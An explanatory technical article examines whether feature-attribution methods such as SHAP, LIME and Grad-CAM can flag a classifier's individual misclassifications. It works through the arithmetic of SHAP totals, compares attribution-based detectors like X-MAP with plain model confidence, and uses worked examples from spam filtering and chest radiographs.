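# Whether feature-attribution explanations reveal a classifier's misclassifications

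## What a feature attribution is and what it would take to reveal an error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or chest radiographs into those that show a collapsed lung and those that don't. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside a large trained network why it classified a given input as it did. Feature attribution is a widely used response to this problem. It gives each part of an input (a word, a column of a table, a pixel) a score for how much that part contributed to a particular prediction. Developers of medical classifiers often display these scores beside the prediction, hoping that readers will notice when the model has relied on the wrong thing. This hope can be tested by checking whether the scores help separate wrong predictions from right ones when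 the true label is unknown.

### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

A classifier computes a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and its developers choose a threshold above which the score counts as a positive prediction. For example, a spam filter with a threshold of 0.5 sends a message that scores 0.9 to the spam folder. This prediction is a true positive if the message is spam and a false positive if it is legitimate. A message that scores 0.3 stays in the inbox, which is a true negative if the message is legitimate and a false negative if it is spam.

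Confidence is how strongly the model's output favours its prediction. With many classes, the usual measure is the probability of the top class. With two classes and a threshold, a natural measure is the margin, the distance between score and threshold, which is 0.4 for the first message above and 0.2 for the second. The threshold need not be 0.5. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tuned a separate threshold for each finding and measured the margin in log-odds, as $\operatorname{logit}(p) - \operatorname{logit}(t)$, where $p$ is the model's probability, $t$ is the threshold and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Even on test images from the hospital that supplied the training data, only 36% of the findings that one of their networks flagged matched the reference labels, so false positives can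 be very common.

A user can see whether a prediction is positive or negative, but not whether it is correct. It therefore makes sense to test error detection separately on positive and negative predictions, as Chapagai and colleagues did, since false positives and false negatives may look quite different inside the model.

### How the main methods obtain their scores

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the model's output is the prize. The SHAP value of feature $i$ for an input $x$ is

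$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $|F|$ is the number of features, and $S$ runs over every subset of $F$ that leaves out $i$. The term $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the values that the features in $S$ take in $x$. The square bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every order of revealing the features one at a time.

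For a two-word example, suppose the spam filter's average output over a background dataset, called the base value, is 0.2. Knowing only that a message contains "free" raises the expected output to 0.5, knowing only that it contains "prize" raises it to 0.4, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. If "free" comes first, it adds 0.3 and "prize" then adds 0.4. If "prize" comes first, it adds 0.2 and "free" then adds 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, "free" adds 0.4 and "prize" adds 0.3. These averages sum to 0.7, exactly the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

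A hundred features have far too many subsets to evaluate, and most models can't accept an input with missing values, so software estimates SHAP values. It fills in the missing values from the background dataset, commonly assuming that features vary independently, and then either samples orderings of the features or fits a weighted linear regression to the results (Kernel SHAP). For a linear model with independent features, the sum simplifies to $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times its deviation from its average.

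*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model with only a few terms to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of that model are the attribution. LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals, but if the classifier's behaviour is strongly non-linear even near the input, a linear model may describe it badly.

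Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. A late layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse grids, the feature maps, each of which records where in the image some visual pattern occurs. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set it out, the method takes the gradient of the score for class $c$ with respect to every cell of feature map $A^k$, and averages it over the cells to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$ for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

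$$L^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

$L^c$ becomes a heatmap when it is stretched over the image. In VGG-16, one of the networks in the paper, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells, so a hot spot marks a region rather than a single pixel.

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM compute attributions from the trained model and the input, and SHAP also uses background data. None of them uses the input's true label. An attribution can therefore reveal an error only if wrong predictions tend to have different attributions from correct ones, and whether they do is an empirical question.

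### Known errors, flawed models and unlabelled predictions

Researchers who recommend attributions for finding mistakes often have different uses in mind. One is to explain an error that somebody already knows about. Selvaraju and colleagues listed photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and drew heatmaps for both the wrong class and the right one. Many mistakes that had looked absurd turned out to have a sensible visual basis. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, where LIME highlighted the fretboard. Such explanations are useful to a developer, but the correct label was already known. These examples also count slightly against catching errors by eye, because wrong predictions came with reasonable-looking explanations.

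Feature attributions are also used to find general flaws in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on search-engine images to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

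Those successes are real, but they don't show that attributions pick out wrong predictions. A classifier that identifies wolves by snow is right about a wolf in the snow for the same bad reason that it is wrong about a husky in the snow. Highlighted snow is evidence that the model is flawed, but it doesn't show which animal is in the picture. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann et al., 2023) trains a second classifier to tell the SHAP values of old data from those of new data. If the second classifier beats chance, the original model is behaving differently on the new data. This result similarly describes two whole datasets and doesn't identify any individual prediction as wrong.

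The remaining use is error detection, which means ranking or flagging individual predictions as probably wrong without access to their true labels. Attributions must be able to do this to be a useful safeguard in individual cases. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished early on between trust in a prediction and trust in a model. To test trust in predictions, they ran a simulation in which they declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. LIME identified such predictions better than the methods it was compared with. But a prediction can depend on an untrustworthy feature and still be correct, so the result bears on error detection only indirectly.

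### Measuring an error detector

An error detector gives each prediction a score, higher for predictions that are more likely to be correct. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) evaluated detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If a classifier errs on 5% of its inputs, a detector that never flags an error is still 95% accurate.

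Suppose three correct predictions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. That makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair of 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

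This figure is easily confused with the classifier's own AUROC, which measures how well the classifier ranks positive inputs above negative ones. To distinguish the two, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call this figure AUROC<sub>f</sub>, where the f stands for failure. The two can differ widely. At its home hospital, one of the chest radiograph networks of Chapagai and colleagues had a classification AUROC of 0.847, averaged over its 14 findings, but its margin separated correct from wrong flags with an AUROC<sub>f</sub> of only 0.646.

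A hospital using a detector will also want to know how many predictions it can keep. It could keep the highest-scoring predictions and hand the rest to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call the share of predictions kept the coverage and the error rate among them the selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. For the five predictions above, the curve is as follows.

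| Predictions kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| all five | 100% | 2 | 40% |

Chapagai and colleagues compute the area under the curve as the average of the last column, here about 0.20, and lower is better. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes choosing a point on the curve either by setting a tolerable risk and maximising coverage or by setting a minimum coverage and minimising risk. A user of this toy detector who tolerates no errors can keep two predictions out of five.

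A third measure is the false-rejection rate at a fixed true-rejection rate, typically 95%. *DOCTOR* (Granese et al., 2021) defines the true-rejection rate as the share of wrong predictions that the detector rejects, and the false-rejection rate as the share of correct predictions that it rejects. In the example, catching both errors means rejecting everything that scores 0.7 or less, which includes one of the three correct predictions, so the false-rejection rate is 33%. The measure is harsh because it depends on the few errors that look most like correct predictions.

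### The confidence baseline

The obvious way to detect errors without attributions is to flag predictions whose top class has a low probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this method and got error-detection AUROCs of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object and 0.82 on film reviews. The networks they used are a decade old, but the method remains the standard baseline.

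Ranking predictions by confidence works even though the probabilities can mislead. On the digits, wrong predictions had an average probability of 86%, but correct predictions tended to score higher still, which is enough for the ranking to be useful. Conversely, a classifier that is right nine times out of ten and gives every prediction a probability of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match its success rate, but its confidence is useless for detecting errors.

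Any detector built on attributions must be compared with this baseline, because the attributions come from the same model as the confidence. A detector that scores an AUROC of 0.9 may have only recovered information already in the output probability. Attributions can also be slow to compute. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one image prediction of a large network, whereas confidence is available with the prediction. A fair test compares the attribution-based score with confidence alone, and then checks whether the two together rank errors better than confidence does. They can do so only if wrong predictions differ in their attributions from right ones made with the same confidence. The most valuable errors to detect would be silent ones, where the model is confident and wrong.

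Attributions can also be good or bad in ways unrelated to error detection. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of these. An attribution is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect to matter, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, whether or not that makes sense to anyone.

There are three views on whether attributions can reveal a misclassification. The first is that they repeat the model's confidence, since the SHAP values of an input add up to the model's output minus the base value. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) hold in *X-MAP*, a study of spam and phishing filters, that misclassified messages have a different pattern of SHAP values from correctly classified ones, and that an automatic detector can pick up the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues rely instead on a human reader who knows the subject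 and can reject a prediction after seeing the reasons for it.

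## The view that a sum of SHAP values repeats the model's confidence

The case for this view is mostly arithmetic. Because of local accuracy, ranking predictions by the sum of their SHAP values gives the same ranking as the model's output. This is true of the complete sum for one class and one base value, but not of every sum that can be formed from SHAP values, and some of the published evidence concerns those other sums.

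### Why the values add up to the score

The Shapley formula averages over all orders of revealing the features, so it helps to start with a single order. Suppose an input has three features and they appear in the order 1, 2, 3. Feature 1 then gets $f_x(\{1\}) - f_x(\varnothing)$, feature 2 gets $f_x(\{1,2\}) - f_x(\{1\})$, and feature 3 gets $f_x(\{1,2,3\}) - f_x(\{1,2\})$. In the sum of these three differences, each intermediate term occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only $f_x(\{1,2,3\})$, which is the model's actual output $f(x)$, and $f_x(\varnothing)$, which is the base value, remain. Every other order leaves the same two terms, and therefore so does the average:

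$$\sum_{i \in F} \phi_i = f(x) - f_x(\varnothing)$$

This property is called local accuracy. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) compares it with efficiency, its counterpart in game theory, which requires the players' shares to add up to the whole team's score. An empty team scores zero, but a classifier has an average output even when no features are known, so the SHAP equation includes a base value.

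Local accuracy fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. A method that gave every feature an equal share would also satisfy it. To single out SHAP values, Lundberg and Lee added two properties, missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency (a feature's value can't fall if the model changes so that the feature's contributions rise or stay the same). They claimed that symmetry, meaning equal credit for features with equal contributions, follows from consistency. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample and restores symmetry as a separate condition. These extra conditions don't affect the total, so the argument about totals applies to any attribution method with local accuracy.

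Suppose SHAP values explain a spam filter's log-odds. For the messages that the filter flags, the margin is the log-odds minus the threshold, and the SHAP total is the log-odds minus the base value. The two differ by the same constant for every message, so they rank the messages identically and have the same error-detection AUROC, which depends only on rank. For the messages that the filter lets through, a lower score means more confidence, so the same result holds for the negative of the total. The ranking is also the same if the SHAP values explain probabilities instead of log-odds, because probability always rises with log-odds.

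In practice the sum may differ slightly from the score, because much SHAP software estimates the values by sampling. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced an algorithm that computes the values exactly for models built from decision trees. With other models there can be a small discrepancy, but it is estimation noise unrelated to the true label.

### A large total can belong to an uncertain prediction

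A developer who wants one confidence measure for both positive and negative predictions might use the absolute value of the SHAP total. This is often worse than the margin, because the absolute total is the prediction's distance from the base value, while confidence is its distance from the threshold. The table below assumes a base value of -2 in log-odds and a probability threshold of 0.5, which is 0 in log-odds.

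| Sum of SHAP values | Log-odds | Probability | Prediction | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -0.5 | -2.5 | 0.08 | negative | 2.5 |
| +0.5 | -1.5 | 0.18 | negative | 1.5 |
| +1.5 | -0.5 | 0.38 | negative | 0.5 |
| +2.2 | +0.2 | 0.55 | positive | 0.2 |
| +4.5 | +2.5 | 0.92 | positive | 2.5 |

The sum of +2.2 is more than four times the size of the sum of -0.5, but its prediction is close to a coin flip. Between 0 and +2, the larger the sum, the less confident the prediction. Base values far below the threshold are normal when positives are rare, as with fraud or most diseases.

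The base value is easy to forget. *Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) introduces SHAP with a small invented spam dataset and describes the sum of a message's SHAP values as its log-odds, which can then be converted to a probability. The sum equals the log-odds only if the base value is zero. If the base value is -2 and the SHAP values sum to +2.2, the log-odds are 0.2 and the probability is 0.55, but omitting the base value gives 0.90.

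*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains that with more than two classes, each feature has a vector of SHAP values, with one component for each class. Each class also has its own base value, so there is a separate total for each class. Suppose a filter's average probabilities are 0.7 for legitimate mail, 0.2 for spam and 0.1 for phishing. A message that it calls legitimate with probability 0.9 has a total of +0.2 for that class. A message that it calls phishing with probability 0.5 has a total of +0.4, although the filter is much less sure of it. Adding up the totals of all three classes doesn't measure confidence either, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so do the base values, which makes the grand total zero for every message.

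### The same identity for class activation maps

Something similar holds for heatmaps from a common type of image classifier. Many convolutional networks end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map $A_k$, a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, with its average. A linear layer then multiplies the averages by weights $w_{kc}$ for class $c$ and adds a bias $b_c$, which gives the class score:

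$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

The class activation map applies the same weights before averaging, so that every cell gets its own value, $M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$. Summing this over all cells and comparing it with the equation above gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

Zhou and colleagues noted this identity, and Chapagai and colleagues restate it in their chest radiograph study. On a 10 by 10 grid, an image whose score is 1.5 above the bias has a map that sums to 150. The sum ranks images for one class exactly as the score does. The bias corresponds to the base value, so the size of the sum again measures distance from the wrong reference point.

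The identity holds only for the complete map, including its negative cells. On a network of this kind, Grad-CAM is the class activation map divided by $HW$ with its negative values set to zero. For example, a 2 by 2 map with cells 6, 2, 1 and -1 and another with cells 12, 0, -1 and -3 both sum to 8, so both class scores are 2 above the bias. Their Grad-CAM versions sum to 2.25 and 3. The class score therefore doesn't determine how much heat a Grad-CAM image contains or where it is.

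### Sums that the score leaves open

Dropping the negative values has the same effect on SHAP. Suppose one message has contributions of +3.2 and -0.2, and another has +8 and -5. Both total +3, and with the same base value they have the same score and the same confidence. But their absolute values sum to 3.4 and 13. Write $P$ for the sum of the positive values and $N$ for the size of the sum of the negative ones. The score fixes $P - N$, but $P + N$ can be anything from $|P - N|$ upwards. In fact

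$$P + N = |P - N| + 2\min(P, N)$$

The first term on the right is the distance from the base value, which the score already provides. The second measures how much evidence cancels out, and makes up 0.4 of the 3.4 and 10 of the 13. An absolute sum might therefore appear to detect errors only because of the first term, and a researcher can check this only by comparing the sum with the score. Once the score is known, any one of $P$, $N$ and $P + N$ determines the other two, so a detector that uses all three alongside the score has only one extra number.

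The amount of cancellation among SHAP values depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the label, though heavy cancellation may still be a reason to doubt some models' predictions. One such choice is how finely the software divides the input. Van Batenburg illustrates SHAP with a 256 by 256 pixel image cut into four large blocks, which yields four values where a pixel-level attribution would yield 65,536. If a model simply adds up the contributions of its features, merging the two features worth +8 and -5 produces one feature worth +3. The absolute sum falls from 13 to 3, but the total doesn't change. Another choice is the background dataset. In a linear model, a new background average can flip a feature's SHAP value from positive to negative. Every total shifts by the same amount, so the ranking by total stays the same, but the ranking by absolute sum can change.

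Individual SHAP values can also be erratic. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) plots the SHAP value of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients in a heart disease model. Even patients of almost the same age had values with opposite signs, because a feature's SHAP value generally depends on all the other features too. Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP values can be stable in a neighbourhood only if the score is stable there. But the score can be stable where the SHAP values aren't, because large changes in individual values can offset one another. A partial sum may therefore vary widely between similar inputs whose scores barely differ.

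### What an attribution can add to the score

SHAP doesn't use the true label, so an attribution can't contain any information about the label beyond what the input and the model together provide. Attributions may still help detect errors, because the model's score reduces each input to a single number, and attributions may distinguish some of the many inputs that share a score.

*Explanation Shift* gives a simple example of this. A model outputs $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 in the training data and $x_2$ lies between 1 and 2. In the new data the two ranges are swapped. The outputs have the same distribution in both datasets, so nobody could detect the change from the scores. But an old input of (0.5, 1.5) has SHAP values of 0 and 0, while a new input of (1.5, 0.5) has values of +1 and -1. Both pairs sum to zero. In the version of this example in *Model Monitoring in the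 Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), the true outcome in the new data is still $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, so the model is exactly as accurate as before. In this example, the attributions show a change that the scores don't, but the change is unrelated to error.

In other cases such a difference does matter. Suppose a filter flags 200 messages, each with a probability of 0.8, and 160 of them are spam. The word "free" has the largest SHAP value in 100 of the messages, and 95 of these are spam. An unfamiliar sender has the largest value in the other 100, and only 65 of these are spam. Confidence is the same for all 200 messages, so its error-detection AUROC is 0.5. A detector that ranks the "free" messages as more likely to be classified correctly reaches 0.73.

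Someone who searched the messages for the word "free" might have discovered the same thing. Either method needs labelled messages from the past to show which cue is less reliable. If a model's probability equals the true frequency of spam among messages with exactly the same features, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of spam whatever the attribution looks like. Attributions can therefore add information to the model's confidence only where its probabilities are wrong for some kinds of input and the attributions help identify those kinds. Zhang and colleagues built X-MAP on the pattern of SHAP values, not their total, so local accuracy is not an objection to it.

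### Tests of SHAP sums

Few studies seem to have directly tested the total SHAP sum as an error detector, perhaps because the arithmetic already determines the result. Some have run closely related tests.

*Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2024) studies a classifier that uses 128 sampling points to identify a radio signal's modulation, or how it encodes data. The researchers altered the signals slightly to mislead the classifier. For each pair of true and predicted modulations, they added up the SHAP values of all points in all signals with that pair. They compared this grid of sums with the confusion matrix, which counts the signals in each pair, and took the resemblance as evidence that SHAP is reliable.

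This is weak evidence. The sum for a pair equals the number of signals in it times their average SHAP total. A pair with 900 signals will usually have a larger sum than a pair with 10, so the grid would look like the confusion matrix even if SHAP values were useless for finding errors. The comparison also sorts the signals by their true labels and doesn't rank individual predictions.

*Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* describes an informal experiment comparing two networks that classify handwritten digits, one 97% accurate and the other 87%. On a shared colour scale, the better network's attributions have many red areas, which mark pixels that raise the probability of a digit, while the worse network's are mostly grey. The article raises the question of whether the distribution of attributions could reveal a network's accuracy when labels are missing.

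Local accuracy means that SHAP values sum to the model's output minus the base value, which suggests that the grey largely reflects low confidence. The worse network spread its probability over several digits. In one case it mistook a zero for a five, giving the two digits a combined probability of 54%, with barely one percentage point between them. If the SHAP values explain probabilities and the base value is around 0.1, the total for "five" is less than 0.2, whereas a prediction with a probability of 0.99 would have a total of about 0.89. Comparing average confidence would have exposed the difference between the two networks with much less work. The experiment did not measure error detection on individual digits.

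Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a sum of SHAP values over a region detects errors. They used the share of positive SHAP values that fell inside the chest, adjusted for the area of the chest in the image. For findings flagged by their convolutional network, this share had an error-detection AUROC of 0.454 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.556 at two hospitals in Vietnam. The margin had AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.685, respectively. The comparison is approximate because they calculated SHAP values for at most 500 radiographs per site but calculated the margin for all flags. For their other network, a vision transformer, the SHAP share had an AUROC between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

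The classifier's score doesn't determine how much of the SHAP total falls in a given region, so these poor results don't follow from local accuracy. They are an empirical finding about one region in one kind of image, and a different partial sum could do better.

### SHAP values of the loss

One version of SHAP does locate error. Lundberg and colleagues showed that SHAP can explain a model's loss instead of its output. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth, for example as the squared error $(f(x) - y)^2$, where $y$ is the true value. The SHAP values for one input then add up to its loss minus a base loss. A positive value means the feature made the prediction worse.

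They tried this on records of 147,000 hospital procedures with 2,185 features, using a model that predicts how long a procedure will take. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the loss attributed to room 6 changed abruptly.

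The same method also found two problems that nobody had introduced deliberately. The loss attributed to general anaesthesia spiked soon after deployment began, and the researchers traced the spike to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic records. A feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, lowered the loss at first but later raised it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long procedures for the condition took.

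All of this requires the true value $y$, because the loss depends on it. A hospital learns how long a procedure took when it ends, so the method is well suited to monitoring a model over months. It can't flag a wrong prediction while the outcome is unknown.

The same is true of classifiers. A common loss for them is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y is the probability that the model gave to the true class. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, this loss exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, exactly when the prediction is wrong. It detects errors perfectly only because computing it requires the true label. If the predicted class is used instead, the loss becomes minus the logarithm of the top probability, which ranks predictions exactly as confidence does.

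### Whether the gap distribution needs the label

Tjoa, Khok and colleagues, in *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI*, report a striking separation between correct and wrong predictions. They make a heatmap $h$ for the class that the network predicts, add it to the image $x$ pixel by pixel, and run the network again. Then they compute what they call the confidence optimisation score:

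$$s = \kappa \cdot [f(x + h) - f(x)]$$

Here $f$ is the list of raw outputs for all $C$ classes, and $\kappa$ is a list with 1 for the true class and $-1/(C-1)$ for each other class. They tested six heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM but not SHAP. On chest radiographs of healthy people and pneumonia patients, correct predictions tended to have higher scores than wrong ones with all six methods. They call this the gap distribution and propose it as an indicator of whether a prediction is correct.

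The score needs the true label, which determines $\kappa$. With two classes, the label alone can produce the gap between correct and wrong predictions. Suppose the network predicts pneumonia, and adding the heatmap raises its output for pneumonia by 3 and lowers its output for healthy by 1. If the patient has pneumonia, the score is $3 + 1 = +4$. If the patient is healthy, the signs in $\kappa$ flip and the score is $-4$. The image, the network and the heatmap are the same in both cases. As long as a heatmap for the predicted class tends to strengthen that class, correct predictions will score above wrong ones, even if the network responds to the heatmap in the same way whether it is right or wrong. Tjoa and colleagues mention the match between the predicted and the true class as a possible reason for the gap.

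The label may also help explain why they found a smaller gap on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If a heatmap raises the predicted class by 4 and doesn't change the other classes, a correct prediction scores +4 in either dataset. A wrong prediction scores -4 with two classes but only about -0.004 with 1,000, so the gap is about half as large.

One use they suggest is catching human labelling errors. The score can be computed there because the images have labels, but a low value may show little more than that the label and the network disagree, which is visible without a heatmap. For unlabelled images, a researcher would have to drop $\kappa$ and test whether the change in the predicted class's own output differs between correct and wrong predictions made with equal confidence. The gap distribution does not show whether it does.

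## The view that SHAP patterns expose errors in text and tabular data

Suppose a spam filter gives two messages the same spam probability, 0.95. In one, the words "prize", "claim" and "urgent" account for most of the score, as they do in hundreds of messages that really were spam. The other is a delivery notice with a long tracking number, and most of its score comes from its length and its many digits. A reader can't distinguish these messages by the filter's confidence, but their SHAP values are quite different.

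The argument is that a classifier's correct predictions of a class are made for similar reasons. Spam messages resemble one another, so a spam filter recognises most of them by the same few groups of words. A legitimate message that lands in the spam folder usually has an accidental combination of suspicious features, which seldom matches a typical one. A prediction made for unusual reasons is therefore suspect even when the model is confident.

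A classifier may correctly flag a new kind of scam for reasons that no earlier spam message shared. It may also wrongly flag a bank's genuine fraud warning for typical reasons, because the warning contains the same words that give away a phishing message. The argument works only if such exceptions are uncommon, which its advocates have to show with data.

### How X-MAP scores a message

Zhang and colleagues trained three simple classifiers: a logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes. The classifiers receive each message as 10,017 numbers, which cover 7,000 word features, 3,000 phrase features and 17 structural features such as length and the number of digits. X-MAP then computes a SHAP value for each feature and splits the values by sign. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ in message $i$, the two parts are

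$$S^{+}_{ij} = \max(\phi_{ij}, 0), \qquad S^{-}_{ij} = \max(-\phi_{ij}, 0)$$

$S^{+}$ holds the support for spam and $S^{-}$ the support for legitimate mail. X-MAP keeps 200 features on each side, ranked by their average contribution in the messages where they contribute, multiplied by the square root of the share of messages where they do. This prevents a word with a huge effect in only two messages from displacing more common words.

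X-MAP next groups the features into topics. It puts the kept values in a table $X$ with a row for each message and a column for each feature, then uses non-negative matrix factorization to approximate $X$ as a product $WH$ of two smaller tables without negative entries. $W$ describes each message in terms of ten topics, and $H$ describes each topic in terms of features. Features that raise the spam score in the same messages, as "prize" and "winner" might, tend to fall in the same topic. X-MAP assigns each feature to the topic where it has the largest weight in $H$, then adds up each message's SHAP values within each topic.

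To get a profile of correct spam predictions, X-MAP averages these topic sums over the true positives and divides by their total, so that the shares add up to 1. It builds another profile from the true negatives. A new message that the classifier calls spam is compared with the true-positive profile, and one that it calls legitimate with the true-negative profile. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for a message with topic shares $p_m$ and a profile with shares $q_m$ is

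$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m p_m \log_2\frac{p_m}{a_m} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m q_m \log_2\frac{q_m}{a_m}, \qquad a_m = \frac{p_m+q_m}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no topic in common. Suppose the profile has 60% prizes, 30% urgency and 10% digits. A message with shares of 50%, 40% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.01, and one with shares of 0%, 10% and 90% has one of about 0.60. X-MAP treats the second message as the more likely error.

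Dividing by the total removes the size of the SHAP values, which reflects the classifier's confidence. X-MAP therefore can't simply be recomputing confidence, although the two may still be correlated, since a message with little evidence of spam may also have uneven shares. Unlike most of the methods below, X-MAP doesn't train a model on labelled errors, but it does need labelled messages to identify which predictions were correct.

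### The divergence of wrong predictions

On text messages, Zhang and colleagues found the difference they expected. With logistic regression, the average divergence from the spam profile was 0.21 for true positives and 0.55 for false positives. The average divergence from the legitimate profile was 0.05 for true negatives and 0.12 for false negatives. The other two classifiers gave similar results for positive predictions. True positives averaged 0.18 and false positives 0.46 with the support vector machine, and the averages with naive Bayes were 0.24 and 0.61.

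The differences are smaller for negative predictions. The support vector machine averaged 0.11 for true negatives and 0.19 for false negatives, and naive Bayes averaged 0.12 and 0.20. Neither pair reaches the minimum twofold difference claimed in the paper's abstract.

False negatives are harder to find, plausibly because many of them lack a strong and coherent spam signal, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A filter accepts a scam because it looks like an ordinary message, so the scam's SHAP values mostly resemble those of legitimate messages.

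### X-MAP against confidence

A difference in averages isn't enough to show that a detector works well, let alone better than the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared X-MAP with DOCTOR, ODIN and REL-U, three detectors that use only the model's output probabilities, and those three performed identically.

Some algebra explains this. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, describe DOCTOR as rejecting a prediction when its estimated odds of being wrong exceed a threshold. One version of DOCTOR estimates the chance of being right as the sum of the squared class probabilities. With two classes and a top probability $p$, the odds of an error are then

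$$\frac{1 - \left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

This is 0.92 for $p = 0.6$ and 0.22 for $p = 0.9$, and it falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1. Another version uses the plain odds $(1-p)/p$, which also fall steadily, so both versions rank predictions exactly as $p$ does. With two classes, $p$ determines the whole output, so the detectors use only one number, and a comparison with any of the three is in effect a comparison with confidence.

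One of X-MAP's eight variants uses the topic shares described above, and the other seven replace them with measures of uncertainty about each topic. The table gives the best X-MAP result for each metric, with the false-rejection rate (FRR) at a true-rejection rate of 95%.

| Classifier | Prediction | AUROC, X-MAP | AUROC, confidence | FRR, X-MAP | FRR, confidence | Better on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
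| Logistic regression | spam | 0.976 | 0.937 | 9% | 63% | X-MAP |
| Logistic regression | legitimate | 0.881 | 0.937 | 36% | 22% | confidence |
| Support vector machine | spam | 0.957 | 0.973 | 24% | 12% | confidence |
| Support vector machine | legitimate | 0.803 | 0.903 | 71% | 34% | confidence |
| Naive Bayes | spam | 0.948 | 0.982 | 45% | 15% | confidence |
| Naive Bayes | legitimate | 0.728 | 0.864 | 81% | 48% | confidence |

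Confidence outperforms X-MAP in ten of the twelve comparisons, even though X-MAP has the advantage of being represented by the best of its eight variants each time. The paper's headline figures, an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-rejection rate of 9%, come from the one row where X-MAP does better, and from a variant that measures how evenly the SHAP values are spread over related topics. With the plain topic shares, the AUROC in that row is 0.941, barely above the 0.937 for confidence.

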